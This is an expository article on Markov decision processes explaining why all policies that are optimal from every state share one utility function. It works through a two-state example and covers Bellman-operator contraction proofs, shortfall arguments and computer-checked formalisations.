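# Why optimal policies agree on the utility of every state

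## States, policies and the expected utility of a state

A Markov decision process is a mathematical model of repeated choice under uncertainty. An agent observes its situation, picks an action, receives a reward and moves to a new situation that depends partly on chance, then chooses again. People in operations research, economics, control theory and artificial intelligence use the model for problems such as keeping aircraft from colliding and setting the temperature of a vat of bacteria.

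The utility of a state, the central quantity in the theory, is the total reward the agent can expect from that state on. It depends on the agent's policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, so strictly speaking a utility belongs to a state and a policy together. When textbooks refer to "the" true utility of a state, they mean its utility under the best policy. This is unambiguous if there is only one best policy, but often there are several, which choose different actions. Under the standard conditions, each state has the same utility under all of them. This is not obvious, and it is easy to state a slightly different version of the claim that is false.

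### The parts of the problem

In the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* of their reinforcement learning textbook, Sutton and Barto (2018) describe a robot that collects empty soda cans in an office. It has two *states*, high battery and low battery. Its *actions* are to search for cans, wait for someone to bring it one or, if the battery is low, go home and recharge. Each can earns a *reward* of 1. If the battery dies during a search, someone has to rescue the robot, and the reward is −3. The *transition probability* P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the next state is s′ when the robot takes action a in state s. For example, a search that begins on a high battery leaves it high with probability α and low with probability 1 − α.

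The word "Markov", after the Russian mathematician Andrey Markov, means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. Sutton and Barto treat this as a requirement on the state rather than on the world. For example, if old batteries drain faster, the state must include the battery's age.

Authors define the reward function differently. Kochenderfer, Wheeler and Wray (2022), in *Exact Solution Methods*, write R(s, a) for the expected reward of taking action a in state s. This notation also covers rewards that depend on the next state, because R(s, a) is then the average over the possible next states.

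To solve such a problem, the agent needs a *policy*, a rule that assigns an action to every state. A fixed list of actions isn't enough, since a list like "search, search, recharge" makes sense only if two searches drain the battery. A policy is usually written π, and π(s) is the action for state s. A policy can also randomise, assigning probabilities to the actions instead. It could depend on the whole history of past states and actions, but Kochenderfer and colleagues consider only policies that depend on the current state, because the future depends only on the current state and action.

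If rewards go on forever, their sum may be infinite, which makes strategies hard to compare. Kochenderfer and colleagues give the example of one strategy that earns 1 on every step and another that earns 100. The second is better, yet both totals are infinite. The usual remedy is a *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, with a reward t steps away multiplied by γ^t. If γ is below 1 and no reward exceeds R_max in size, the total cannot exceed R_max/(1 − γ). With γ = 1/2, the two strategies have totals of 2 and 200, so they can be compared.

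Discounting by γ is equivalent to an interest rate of 1/γ − 1, as Russell and Norvig (2010) point out in *Making Complex Decisions*, a chapter in the third edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. A discount factor of 1/2 therefore corresponds to 100% interest per step. An agent with this discount factor is very impatient, but the value keeps the arithmetic short.

### What the expectation averages over

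The utility of state s under policy π is

U^π(s) = E[ Σ γ^t R(S_t, A_t) ], with S_0 = s,

where the sum runs over t = 0, 1, 2 and so on. S_t is the state at time t and A_t is the action the agent takes there. They have capital letters because they are random: before the agent sets out, nobody knows which states it will pass through.

E is the expectation over the possible sequences of states, with the policy and starting state fixed. Russell and Song, in their 2021 Berkeley lecture slides *Markov Decision Processes*, calculate it by multiplying the discounted sum of rewards along each sequence by the probability of that sequence, then adding up the results. If the policy is randomised, these probabilities also account for the agent's random choices of action.

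Take a machine that earns 1 on every step it runs and, after each step, breaks down for good with probability 1/2. Let γ = 1/2. With probability 1/2 the machine runs for a single step, and the total is 1. With probability 1/4 it runs for two steps, for a discounted total of 1 + 1/2 = 1.5. With probability 1/8 it manages three steps and 1.75. Carrying on in this way,

(1/2 × 1) + (1/4 × 1.5) + (1/8 × 1.75) + … = 4/3.

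The value 4/3 is an average over runs, and no single run earns exactly that amount. Hahsler's *MDP*, a set of course notes with working code, estimates such an average by simulating the policy a thousand times from the same state and taking the mean.

There is a quicker way to get the exact number. The machine earns 1 now, and with probability 1/2 it will still be running at the next step, in exactly the position it is in today. So its utility U satisfies U = 1 + (1/2)(1/2)U, and hence U = 4/3. The same reasoning works for any deterministic policy in any state:

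U^π(s) = R(s, π(s)) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) U^π(s′),

where the sum now runs over the possible next states s′. In words, the utility of a state is the reward now plus the discounted average utility of wherever the agent goes next. There is one such equation for each state and one unknown for each state, and the equations are linear. With γ below 1 they have exactly one solution. Kochenderfer and colleagues solve them as a single matrix equation, at a cost that grows with the cube of the number of states. With two states, a pencil is enough.

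### A problem with two states

The states are A and B, and γ = 1/2. In A, the agent can "work", which gives a reward of 1 and leaves it in A, or "invest", which gives 0 and takes it to B. In B, it can "collect", which gives 3 and takes it back to A, or "wait", which gives 0 and leaves it in B. Nothing here is random, so each policy produces one path from each state, and the expected utility of the state is the utility of that path.

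Two choices in each of two states make four deterministic policies. In the table, a stands for U^π(A) and b for U^π(B).

| Policy (in A / in B) | Equation for A | Equation for B | U^π(A) | U^π(B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| work / collect | a = 1 + a/2 | b = 3 + a/2 | 2 | 4 |
| invest / collect | a = b/2 | b = 3 + a/2 | 2 | 4 |
| work / wait | a = 1 + a/2 | b = b/2 | 2 | 0 |
| invest / wait | a = b/2 | b = b/2 | 0 | 0 |

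Only the equations for invest/collect take any work to solve. Substituting the second into the first gives a = 3/2 + a/4, so a = 2, and then b = 4. Summing the discounted rewards confirms the value of a. From A, the policy earns 0, 3, 0, 3 and so on, worth 3/2 + 3/8 + 3/32 + … = 2. Work/collect earns 1 on every step from A, worth 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …, which is also 2.

So two policies that act differently in A have exactly the same utility in both states. This tie depends on the discount factor. For a general γ, working forever is worth 1/(1 − γ) from A, while alternating between investing and collecting is worth 3γ/(1 − γ²), and these are equal only at γ = 1/2. At γ = 0.9, investing and collecting is worth 14.2 and working is worth 10; at γ = 0.1, investing and collecting is worth much less than working. Sutton and Barto give a similar exercise, in which the agent repeatedly chooses between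 1 now and 2 a step later, and the two policies also tie at γ = 1/2. Ties can also arise in more ordinary ways, for instance when two routes to the same place are equally long.

### Two meanings of "optimal"

A policy is *optimal from s* if no other policy has a higher utility when the agent starts in s. The set of these policies is written argmax_π U^π(s), while max_π U^π(s) is a number, the highest utility that any policy achieves from s. Textbooks often write that "the optimal policy" equals an argmax, even though the set can contain more than one policy.

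In the column for A, the maximum is 2, and the argmax contains work/collect, invest/collect and work/wait. In the column for B, the maximum is 4, and the argmax contains only work/collect and invest/collect. Work/wait is in the argmax for A because an agent that starts in A and works never gets to B, so its bad plan for B doesn't lower its expected utility.

A policy is *best from every state* if it is optimal from each state, meaning that it belongs to every state's argmax set. Work/collect and invest/collect are both best from every state. Much of the literature calls such a policy "uniformly optimal". Sutton and Barto use "optimal" alone for this stronger property, meaning that the policy's utility is at least as high as every other policy's in all states.

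The *true utility* U(s) is the maximum expected utility that any policy achieves from state s, taken separately for each state. (If no policy attains a maximum, U(s) is the least upper bound of what policies can achieve.) Here U(A) = 2 and U(B) = 4. This definition alone does not guarantee that a single policy achieves both values.

Randomised policies change less than one might expect. An agent that flips a coin in A between working and investing, and always collects in B, also has utilities 2 and 4, whatever the bias of the coin. So if the agent may randomise, there are infinitely many policies that are best from every state. None of them beats the deterministic ones, though; as Kochenderfer and colleagues note, a Markov decision process always has an optimal policy that is deterministic. (They are thinking of the standard discounted case.)

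### Where the question comes from

The theory dates from the 1950s and became a subject in its own right with Richard Bellman's *Dynamic Programming* (1957). Bellman's principle of optimality holds that, whatever the first state and the first decision, the remaining decisions must be optimal for the state that results. The Bellman equation follows from this principle. It resembles the equation for a fixed policy, except that the agent takes the best action in each state instead of a prescribed one. Taking the maximum over actions makes the equations nonlinear, and Bellman solved them by starting from a guess at the utilities and improving it step by step. Russell and Song credit the equation to Lloyd Shapley, whose 1953 paper on games with chance moves contains the one-player problem as a special case, though people recognised this only later.

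Ronald Howard published a different method in 1960, which improves a policy rather than a guess at the utilities. It solves the linear equations for the current policy, uses the resulting utilities to look for a better action in each state, and switches wherever it finds one. It repeats these steps until no switch is an improvement. On the two-state problem, an agent that starts with work/wait finds that collecting is better than waiting in B, switches, and stops at work/collect. An agent that starts with invest/collect finds nothing to improve and stops immediately. Howard's method returns an optimal policy, but which one it returns can depend on the starting policy.

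Most of the literature calls U^π the value function of π. Poole and Mackworth write it as V^π in *Decision Processes*, and Sutton and Barto use a lowercase v.

The puzzle about "the" utility of a state arises from the order in which Russell and Norvig introduce their terms. They first define U^π(s), then define an optimal policy for each starting state s as one that maximizes U^π(s), with a subscript s to mark where the agent begins. They then state what they call a remarkable consequence of discounting over an unlimited future, that "the optimal policy is independent of the starting state". They argue informally that if one policy is optimal from a, another is optimal from b, and both reach a third state c, there is no good reason for their actions at c to differ. So they drop the subscript, and only then define the true utility of a state as its utility under the optimal policy.

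This fails on the two-state problem if taken literally. Three policies are optimal for A. If we pick work/wait, drop the subscript and use it to evaluate B, the "true utility" of B is 0, whereas picking work/collect would make it 4. The argument about the third state does not prevent this, because work/wait never reaches B when it starts from A. Russell and Norvig surely mean a policy that is best from every state, and their definition is sound on that reading. In a footnote, they add that the claim fails for problems with a deadline and for other ways of combining rewards over time. They base the proof on the uniqueness of the utility function, which they establish one section later.

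Other texts close the gap in the definition itself. Hahsler, whose notes follow the same textbook chapter but attach rewards to transitions, requires the optimal policy to maximise U^π(s) for all s, and so do Kochenderfer and colleagues. This rules out work/wait but assumes that some policy can meet the requirement. Sutton and Barto define the optimal value of a state directly as a max, without choosing a policy. They then assert without proof that at least one policy is best from every state and that all such policies share the same values. These two claims are distinct from each other and from the uniqueness claim in Russell and Norvig's footnote, which concerns solutions of the Bellman equation rather than policies.

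## A discounted problem with two best policies: the proof that they agree

Suppose that two policies, π and π′, are both best from every state. Then in any state s,

U^π(s) ≥ U^π′(s), because π is optimal from s, and

U^π′(s) ≥ U^π(s), because π′ is optimal from s.

So the two utilities are equal, which proves that policies that are best from every state share one utility function. In the two-state problem, work/collect and invest/collect therefore had to have the same utilities. *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, a set of lecture notes by Grand-Clément (2026), derives the result in one sentence from the definition of a best policy.

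This argument doesn't use discounting or the Markov property, and it also works for policies that randomise or remember the past. U^π(s) can be any number that ranks the policies from s, not just an expected sum of rewards, provided both policies are among those the agent may use.

The two-line argument applies only to policies that are best from every state, and there may be no such policy. For example, an agent might have only two policies to choose from. The first is worth 2 from A and 0 from B, and the second is worth 0 from A and 4 from B. The true utilities are then 2 for A and 4 for B, but neither policy achieves both, so the argument is still valid but applies to neither policy.

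In a discounted Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions, at least one policy has a utility at least as high as every other policy's in every state. *The Fundamental Theorem*, a lecture from a course on reinforcement learning theory, treats this as the surprising part of the subject. Each policy can be plotted as a point, with its utility in each state as a coordinate. Most collections of points have no member that is at least as high as all the others in every coordinate, but the points for these policies always do. In the two-state problem, the deterministic policies give the points (2, 4), (2, 0) and (0, 0), and (2, 4) is at least as high as the others in both coordinates.

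Such a policy is easy to construct if the agent has memory. If one policy is optimal from A and another is optimal from B, an agent that remembers where it started can follow the one that is optimal from that state. Grand-Clément uses this construction in problems where the transition probabilities are uncertain. The theorem proved below is stronger because it gives an optimal policy that needs neither memory nor randomness. The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, bounded rewards and γ below 1.

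### The Bellman operator

Take any guess at the utilities, right or wrong, with one number U(s) for each state. The *Bellman operator* T turns it into a new guess:

(TU)(s) = max_a [ R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) U(s′) ],

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. Grand-Clément reads this kind of formula as a game that the agent plays for one step and then quits, with a final payment of U(s′) if it has reached s′. The number in brackets is what the agent can expect if it chooses action a. Call it the *score* of a under U (much of the literature writes it Q). Then (TU)(s) is the highest score in state s.

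In the two-state problem, write a guess as (a, b), with a for state A and b for state B. Then

T(a, b) = ( max(1 + a/2, b/2), max(3 + a/2, b/2) ).

The first entry compares working with investing, and the second compares collecting with waiting.

A guess solves the Bellman equation exactly when T leaves it unchanged, that is, when it is a *fixed point* of T. The pair (2, 4) is a fixed point. In A, working scores 1 + 1 = 2 and investing scores 4/2 = 2, so the maximum is 2. In B, collecting scores 3 + 1 = 4 and waiting scores 2, so the maximum is 4.

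Each policy π that depends only on the current state also has its own operator, T_π. Instead of the highest score, T_π uses the score of the action that π picks, or the average score weighted by π's probabilities if π randomises. The linear equations for U^π in the previous section can be written as T_π U^π = U^π.

### Why there is exactly one fixed point

The proof rests on two properties of T.

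The first is that T is *monotone*, meaning that if U(s) ≤ V(s) in every state, then (TU)(s) ≤ (TV)(s) in every state. An action's score is a reward plus a discounted average of the final payments, weighted by probabilities, which are never negative. Higher payments therefore cannot lower any action's score, so they cannot lower the highest score either.

The second is that T is a *contraction*, meaning that it shrinks the largest gap between two guesses by at least the factor γ. Let d be the largest gap between U and V in any state, so that V(s) ≤ U(s) + d everywhere. If every payment in U goes up by d, every score goes up by exactly γd, because the probabilities add up to 1 and the agent gets the payment one step later. Since T is monotone,

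TV ≤ T(U + d) = TU + γd.

Swapping U and V in the same reasoning gives TU ≤ TV + γd, so the new guesses differ by at most γd in every state. The argument also works for T_π. Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026) explain in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* that in that case the gap after the update is γ times an average of the old gaps, and an average cannot exceed the largest of them.

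T therefore has at most one fixed point. If it had two, with a largest gap of d between them, T would leave both unchanged and the gap would still be d. But T shrinks the gap to γd or less, so d must be 0.

To show that T has a fixed point, we start from any guess and apply T repeatedly. If the first update changes no entry by more than c, the second changes none by more than γc, the third none by more than γ²c, and so on. These bounds have a finite sum, so the guesses converge to a limit. Applying T to this limit gives the limit of the updated guesses, which is the same limit, so it is a fixed point. This is Banach's fixed-point theorem.

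Here are the first updates in the two-state problem from two different guesses.

| Updates | From (0, 0) | From (10, 0) | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | (10, 0) | 10 |
| 1 | (1, 3) | (6, 8) | 5 |
| 2 | (1.5, 3.5) | (4, 6) | 2.5 |
| 3 | (1.75, 3.75) | (3, 5) | 1.25 |
| Limit | (2, 4) | (2, 4) | 0 |

The gap between the two columns halves at every update, which is the minimum reduction when γ = 1/2. An update can reduce a gap by more than half. For example, the guess (0, 0) is 4 away from the fixed point in its worse entry, and one update brings it within 1.

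The guesses in the first column only rise, because T(0, 0) is at least (0, 0) in both entries and T is monotone. In the second column, the guesses only fall from (6, 8) on. If an update lowers no entry of a guess, the fixed point is at least as high as the guess in every state. If an update raises no entry, the fixed point is no higher than the guess in any state. So after three updates, the fixed point is known to lie between (1.75, 3.75) and (3, 5).

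A single column is also enough to decide when to stop. Grand-Clément notes that if updating a guess changes no entry by more than ε(1 − γ), that guess is within ε of the fixed point. The step from (1.5, 3.5) to (1.75, 3.75) changes each entry by 0.25, so (1.5, 3.5) is within 0.5 of the fixed point, and in this case it is exactly 0.5 away.

### A policy that attains the fixed point

So far the fixed point U* is only the solution of an equation. To connect it to something the agent can do, we pick in each state an action with the highest score under U*. Such an action exists because the number of actions is finite. These choices form a greedy policy for U*, which we call π.

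Since π always takes an action with the highest score, T_π U* = TU* = U*. So U* satisfies the linear equations for π. Their only solution is U^π, so U^π(s) = U*(s) for every state s.

This step chooses an action separately in each state and then joins these choices into one policy. That works because the score of an action in A depends on U*, which is already fixed, and not on what the agent will do in B. Textbooks can pass over this too quickly. Schäffeler and Abdulaziz (2022), in *Formally Verified Solution Methods for Markov Decision Processes*, follow Martin Puterman's standard textbook in defining the Bellman operator as the best result over entire policies rather than single actions. This definition requires a proof that the best result is well defined in all states at once, which they report is missing from the book. They prove it using the fact that changing the action in one state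 doesn't affect the one-step result in any other.

A greedy policy for a wrong guess can be very bad. Under the guess (0, 10), investing beats working in A by 5 to 1, and waiting beats collecting in B by 5 to 3. The greedy policy is therefore invest/wait, the worst of the four deterministic policies. Its utility is 0 from both states because the agent keeps waiting in B and never collects.

The guess doesn't have to be perfect. An error of ε in the utilities moves each score by at most γε. Under the correct utilities, collecting scores 4 and waiting scores 2, so errors can reverse this order only if they move the two scores by a total of 2 or more. With γ = 1/2, that takes an error of at least 2. So any guess within less than 2 of (2, 4) has a greedy policy that collects in B, and every such policy is best from every state. Repeated updates bring any starting guess that close after finitely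 many steps. In general, Grand-Clément shows that an agent that is greedy for a guess with error ε loses at most 2εγ/(1 − γ) in utility.

### Why no other policy does better

It remains to show that no policy gets more than U*(s) from any state, even if it randomises or uses its entire history. Define the *shortfall* of an action as

Δ(s, a) = U*(s) − [ R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) U*(s′) ].

The shortfall of an action a in state s is the amount by which its score under U* falls below the highest score in s. It is never negative, and it is zero exactly for the actions that attain the maximum. In the two-state problem, working, investing and collecting each have a shortfall of 0, and waiting has a shortfall of 2.

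Let the agent start in s and follow any policy π at all. Suppose it has reached state S_t at time t, with whatever history, and takes action A_t. By the Markov property, the probabilities of the next state depend only on S_t and A_t. So, given the history and the action, the reward plus the discounted average of U* at the next state comes to U*(S_t) − Δ(S_t, A_t). Multiply this equation by γ^t, take expectations and add up the equations for times 0 to n. Every U* term in the middle appears once on each side and cancels, which leaves

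E[ Σ γ^t R(S_t, A_t) ] + γ^(n+1) E[ U*(S_(n+1)) ] = U*(s) − E[ Σ γ^t Δ(S_t, A_t) ],

with both sums running from 0 to n. As n grows, the second term on the left goes to zero, because U* is bounded and γ is below 1. Hence

U^π(s) = U*(s) − E[ Σ γ^t Δ(S_t, A_t) ],

where the sum now runs over all times.

In words, the utility of a policy is U* minus the expected discounted total of its mistakes. No mistake has a negative size, so no policy gets more than U*(s) from s. The greedy policy makes no mistakes and gets exactly U*(s), so it is best from every state, and U* is the true utility U. This completes the existence proof and also proves the third claim, that the true utility is the only solution of the Bellman equation.

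Grand-Clément proves the result with an inequality instead of shortfalls. The version with shortfalls is a special case of the performance difference lemma, which Belomestny and colleagues count among the basic tools of reinforcement learning theory. Its advantage is that it shows exactly how much utility a bad policy loses. Under invest/wait from A, investing has no shortfall, but from time 1 on the agent waits, with a shortfall of 2 each time. The total is 2/2 + 2/4 + 2/8 + … = 2, so the utility is 2 − 2 = 0. The method also works when the agent's choices depend on its history, so that no table of states and actions describes them. For example, an agent that starts in B, waits once, and then collects whenever it is in B has a single shortfall of 2, at time 0, so its utility from B is 4 − 2 = 2.

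*The Fundamental Theorem* deals with history differently. It counts how often the agent is expected to take each action in each state, with a visit at time t counting as γ^t. These counts form the policy's *occupancy measure*, and the utility is the sum of the rewards weighted by them. For any policy and any one starting state, some policy without memory has the same occupancy measure, and so the same utility from that state. Its probability of taking an action in a state is the count for that action divided by the total count for the state.

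For example, an agent could start in A, work once, and then alternate between investing and collecting. Its count for working is 1. Its count for investing is 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/32 + … = 2/3, and its count for collecting is 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + … = 1/3. The utility is 1 × 1 + 0 × 2/3 + 3 × 1/3 = 2. The matching policy without memory works in A with probability 1/(1 + 2/3) = 3/5, invests there otherwise, and always collects in B. Starting from A, it has the same counts and the same utility.

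The matching policy can depend on the starting state. Suppose an agent invests and then waits forever if it started in A, but collects and then works forever if it started in B. Its utilities are 0 from A and 4 from B. No single policy without memory has both utilities, because to get 4 from B it would have to collect and then earn 2 from A, which would make its utility from A 2 instead of 0. The proof still holds because it only has to show, for each starting state separately, that memory cannot raise the highest achievable utility.

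### One utility function, many policies

The shortfall formula also identifies all the best policies. A policy attains U(s) from s exactly when its expected total shortfall is zero, which means that, with probability 1, the agent always takes an action with the highest score. A policy that depends only on the current state is best from every state exactly when, in each state, every action it gives positive probability attains the maximum in the Bellman equation.

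In A, working and investing both score 2, and in B only collecting scores 4. The agent can therefore mix working and investing in any proportion, as long as it always collects in B, which is why the bias of the coin made no difference in the previous section. No other policies that depend only on the current state are best from every state. Grand-Clément proves more generally that if two policies of this kind are both best from every state, so is any mixture that randomises between their actions in each state. The set of these best policies is therefore convex, and here it is a line segment from work/collect to invest/collect.

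If the agent has memory, many more policies are optimal. The agent can work on its first visit to A and invest on its second, or invest only on dates that are prime numbers. As long as it always collects in B, its utilities are 2 and 4. This is why Grand-Clément recommends saying "a" solution to such a problem rather than "the" solution. It is still correct to say "the" utilities, because they are the same for every optimal policy.

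Ties are common. *The Fundamental Theorem* illustrates this by adding a copy of each action, with the same rewards and transition probabilities. If the original action attained the maximum, its copy does too. In a problem with 20 states and one best action in each, the copies increase the number of best deterministic policies from one to 2^20, or more than a million, without changing the utilities.

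The tie in A, however, holds only at γ = 1/2. Raising γ to 0.51 increases the utility of A from 2 to about 2.07 and that of B from 4 to about 4.05. Investing is then strictly better than working. Working has a shortfall of about 0.013, and an agent that works forever from A loses about 0.027 in total. A small change in the discount factor therefore changes the utilities only slightly, but it reduces the number of best policies that depend only on the current state from infinitely many to one.

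After the first update from either guess, the table's entry for B is 2 higher than its entry for A. Whenever the entries differ by this amount, working scores 1 + a/2 and investing scores (a + 2)/2, where a is the entry for A. These scores are equal, and the next update keeps the difference at 2. So working and investing tie in A after one update, long before the utilities are accurate.

Belomestny and colleagues prove that a deterministic policy that depends only on the current state is best from every state exactly when its own utility function solves the Bellman equation. We can therefore test such a policy without knowing the true utilities in advance. Work/wait has utilities (2, 0), and T(2, 0) = (2, 4). The entry for B changes, so the policy fails the test. Work/collect and invest/collect both have utilities (2, 4), and T(2, 4) = (2, 4), so both pass.

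The true utilities are also the solution of a linear program, a problem of minimising a linear quantity under linear constraints, in a formulation that Grand-Clément traces to d'Epenoux in 1960. They are the smallest numbers that are at least as high as every score. In the two-state problem, one minimises a + b subject to four constraints:

| Action | Constraint | At a = 2, b = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Work in A | a ≥ 1 + a/2 | 2 = 2 |
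| Invest in A | a ≥ b/2 | 2 = 2 |
| Collect in B | b ≥ 3 + a/2 | 4 = 4 |
| Wait in B | b ≥ b/2 | 4 > 2 |

The first constraint forces a to be at least 2, and the third then forces b to be at least 4. These minimum values also satisfy the other two constraints, so (2, 4) is the solution. A best policy can use an action exactly when that action's constraint holds with equality. Two actions in A meet this condition, so they tie.

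### Where the contraction argument comes from

The contraction argument is older than the name "Markov decision process". It appears in Shapley's 1953 paper, *Stochastic Games*, in which two players with opposed interests choose their actions simultaneously. After each step, the game ends with some positive probability. The probability that it continues plays the role of γ, since a later reward counts only if the players get that far. Shapley's update uses the value of the one-step game between the two players instead of the highest score, and he showed that this update shrinks the gap between any two guesses. With only one player, that value is the highest score, and the update becomes the Bellman operator.

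David Blackwell's *Discounted Dynamic Programming* (1965) extended the theory to much more general sets of states and actions. It also isolated the two facts that make the contraction proof short: the operator is monotone, and adding a constant to every entry of a guess raises the result by γ times that constant. Economists still check these two facts, known as Blackwell's conditions, to show that an operator is a contraction.

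Eric Denardo took the last step in *Contraction Mappings in the Theory Underlying Dynamic Programming* (1967). He started from an abstract operator, assumed it was a monotone contraction, and derived the main results without mentioning transition probabilities. One proof then covers many models, including some in which the agent spends a random amount of time in each state. Grand-Clément's lecture notes take the same approach. Their proofs that the standard algorithms converge use only monotonicity, contraction and the fact that some policy attains the maximum.

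### Computer-checked proofs

Several groups have checked parts of this theorem with a proof assistant, a program in which people write definitions, theorems and proofs in a formal language. Its kernel, a small core program, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic, but it cannot check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* (2025), which is about proofs in the proof assistant Lean, leaves that judgement to human experts. For this theorem, the definition of "optimal" needs checking because it can refer to different sets of policies.

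In *CertRL*, Vajjha, Shinnar and colleagues (2020) used the proof assistant Coq to prove that, for finitely many states, the Bellman operator is a contraction and repeated updates converge to the utilities of an optimal policy. In their results for an unlimited future, "optimal" means optimal among *stationary* policies, those that don't depend on the time step. They also proved a result for a fixed number of steps without this restriction. As a test, they defined a small grid world in Coq, where a turtle collects stars and sometimes moves in the wrong direction. They proved that this world meets their definition of a Markov decision process, so all their theorems apply to it.

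A year later, *Formalising the Foundations of Discrete Reinforcement Learning in Isabelle/HOL* (Chevallier and Fleuriot, 2021) derived the Bellman equation from first principles in a different proof assistant, Isabelle. It also proved that a "universally optimal" policy exists when the discount factor is below 1.

The most complete version is also in Isabelle. Schäffeler and Abdulaziz define the utility of a policy as textbooks do, through the probabilities of infinite sequences of states and actions. They prove that this definition agrees with the one both earlier projects started from, a formula that adds up the expected rewards step by step. They also correct a mistake in a textbook proof about a faster variant of the repeated updates, and produce programs, proved correct, that can solve problems with millions of transitions.

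The proof files have since had updates. Schäffeler and Abdulaziz (2026), in *Markov Decision Processes with Rewards*, cover every main step of the proof above, under names that partly follow the numbering in Puterman's book:

| Step | Name in the Isabelle files |
|---|---|
| T shrinks gaps by the factor γ | contraction-L |
| A guess is a fixed point exactly when it is the true utility | Lb-fix-iff-opt |
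| A policy attains the true utility exactly when its own utility is a fixed point | thm-6-2-6 |
| With finitely many actions in each state, a deterministic policy that looks only at the current state attains the true utility | thm-6-2-10 |

Here the true utility is the least upper bound over all policies, including those that randomise and depend on the entire history. The files also allow countably many states, which is more general than the proof above. Other lemmas cover the rule for ties, which says that a policy that depends only on the current state, randomised or not, is best from every state exactly when it attains the maximum under the true utilities. The two-line argument needs no separate lemma, because two best policies agree by definition if a best policy is one whose utility equals the true utility in every state.

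Work in Lean is more scattered. *TorchLean* (2026), a project mainly about neural networks, proves that the discounted Bellman operators are monotone contractions, which implies that the fixed point is unique. Another library, *Formalizing Markov Decision Processes in Lean*, defines finite decision processes and their histories. Its list of results includes no Bellman equation or theorem on optimal policies, and some of its proofs about counting histories are marked as incomplete.

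History-dependent policies shouldn't be an obstacle in Lean. Defining their utilities requires a probability distribution over infinite sequences in which each step may depend on everything before it. *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes* (2026) notes that Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, already constructs such distributions.

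## The same problem judged from one starting state

An agent often starts in a known state, and many texts judge a policy only by how well it does from there. The lecture slides *6.231 Dynamic Programming*, for example, call a policy optimal if it has the lowest expected cost from a given initial state. By that standard, two optimal policies can give other states different utilities.

In the two-state problem with γ = 1/2, the work/wait policy is optimal from A, where its utility is 2, but its utility from B is 0 instead of the optimal 4.

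Values in between are possible too. Suppose the agent always works in A and would collect in B with probability y. Its utility from A is 2 whatever y is. Its utility from B satisfies b = 4y + (1 − y)b/2, so b = 8y/(1 + y), which rises from 0 to 4 as y goes from 0 to 1. So for every utility between 0 and 4, the set argmax_π U^π(A) contains a policy that gives B that utility.

### Two policies that meet in a third state

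Russell and Norvig argue informally in *Making Complex Decisions* that if two policies are optimal from different starting states and both reach a third state c, there is no good reason for them to differ from then on. Much of this is right. In a discounted Markov decision process, what the agent can still earn from c doesn't depend on how or when it got there. The rewards it has already collected are fixed, and a delay of t steps multiplies all later rewards by the same factor γ^t, which doesn't change how the options rank. So the agent faces the same problem at c under either policy, and has to solve it as well as possible in both cases.

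So the two policies have the same utility at c, but they may take different actions there. For example, work/collect and invest/collect are both optimal from B, and both reach A after one step. The first then works and the second invests. The two actions tie, so neither choice is better.

The argument also covers only the states that both policies reach, so it doesn't apply to work/wait's plan for B. Russell and Norvig base their proof on the uniqueness of the utility function, which doesn't help here because work/wait's utilities don't solve the Bellman equation. Grand-Clément lists as a common misconception about the theorem the belief that a policy that is optimal from a given start must have utilities that solve the Bellman equation.

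### What holds in the states the agent reaches

*Sequential Decision Making*, a chapter of course notes on robot autonomy, includes the missing condition. It states that the rest of an optimal policy is optimal from a later state if that state is reachable. The notes use routes on a map as an example. If the best route from a to e goes through b, then its second leg is the best route from b to e, because a better second leg would improve the whole route.

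The same replacement works when chance is involved, and it gives a numerical bound. Let π be a policy that depends only on the current state. Suppose that an agent that starts in s and follows π is in state c at time t with probability p, where p is above 0. Then

U(s) − U^π(s) ≥ γ^t p (U(c) − U^π(c)).

To prove this, change the agent's plan. It still follows π, but if it is in c at time t, it switches for good to a policy that is optimal from c. Nothing changes before time t, or in runs where the agent is somewhere else at time t. In the other runs, which have total probability p, the expected utility from time t on rises from U^π(c) to U(c). Seen from the start, that gain is multiplied by γ^t. So the new plan is worth

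U^π(s) + γ^t p (U(c) − U^π(c))

from s. The agent needs a clock to carry it out, but as the previous section proved, no plan is worth more than U(s), even with memory. Rearranging gives the bound.

If π is optimal from s, the left side of the bound is 0. Since γ^t p is positive, U(c) − U^π(c) cannot be positive, and it is never negative, so it is 0. A policy that is optimal from s therefore attains the true utility of every state it reaches from s with positive probability. The corrected claim about the third state is that two policies, each optimal from its own starting state, agree on the utility of every state they both reach with positive probability, even if their starting states differ.

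Invest/wait illustrates the bound. From A, the agent is certain to be in B at time 1, where it earns 0 instead of 4, so the loss from A must be at least 1/2 × 1 × 4 = 2. The true utility of A is 2 and invest/wait earns 0 from there, so the loss equals the bound.

The condition that π has no memory matters. An agent with memory could alternate between investing and collecting if it started in A, but wait forever if it started in B. This agent is optimal from A and visits B, yet its utility from B is 0, because it acts differently in B when it starts there than when it arrives from A. For such an agent, the argument applies to its expected utility after arriving in c, not to U^π(c).

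For policies that are only nearly optimal, the bound can be very weak. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the agent is in c only at time 20, with probability 0.01. Then γ^t p is about 0.0012, so a policy that loses 0.01 from s could lose up to about 8.2 from c. Algorithms that stop at an approximate answer may therefore return a policy that is good from the starting state but bad in states the agent reaches late or rarely.

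### Starting from a random state

Grand-Clément lets the starting state be random. If μ(s) is the probability of starting in s, a policy's expected utility is Σ μ(s) U^π(s). He calls a policy *optimal* if it maximises this sum for the given μ, and *uniformly optimal* if it does so for every μ. A policy is uniformly optimal exactly when it is best from every state, since μ can put all its probability on any single state.

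The two notions coincide if μ gives every state positive probability. Some policy attains the true utility in all states, so the highest possible sum is Σ μ(s) U(s). An optimal policy π has to match it, which means that

Σ μ(s) (U(s) − U^π(s)) = 0.

No term in this sum is negative, so every term is 0. Since every μ(s) is positive, U^π(s) = U(s) in every state. All optimal policies, including those with memory, therefore give each state the same utility.

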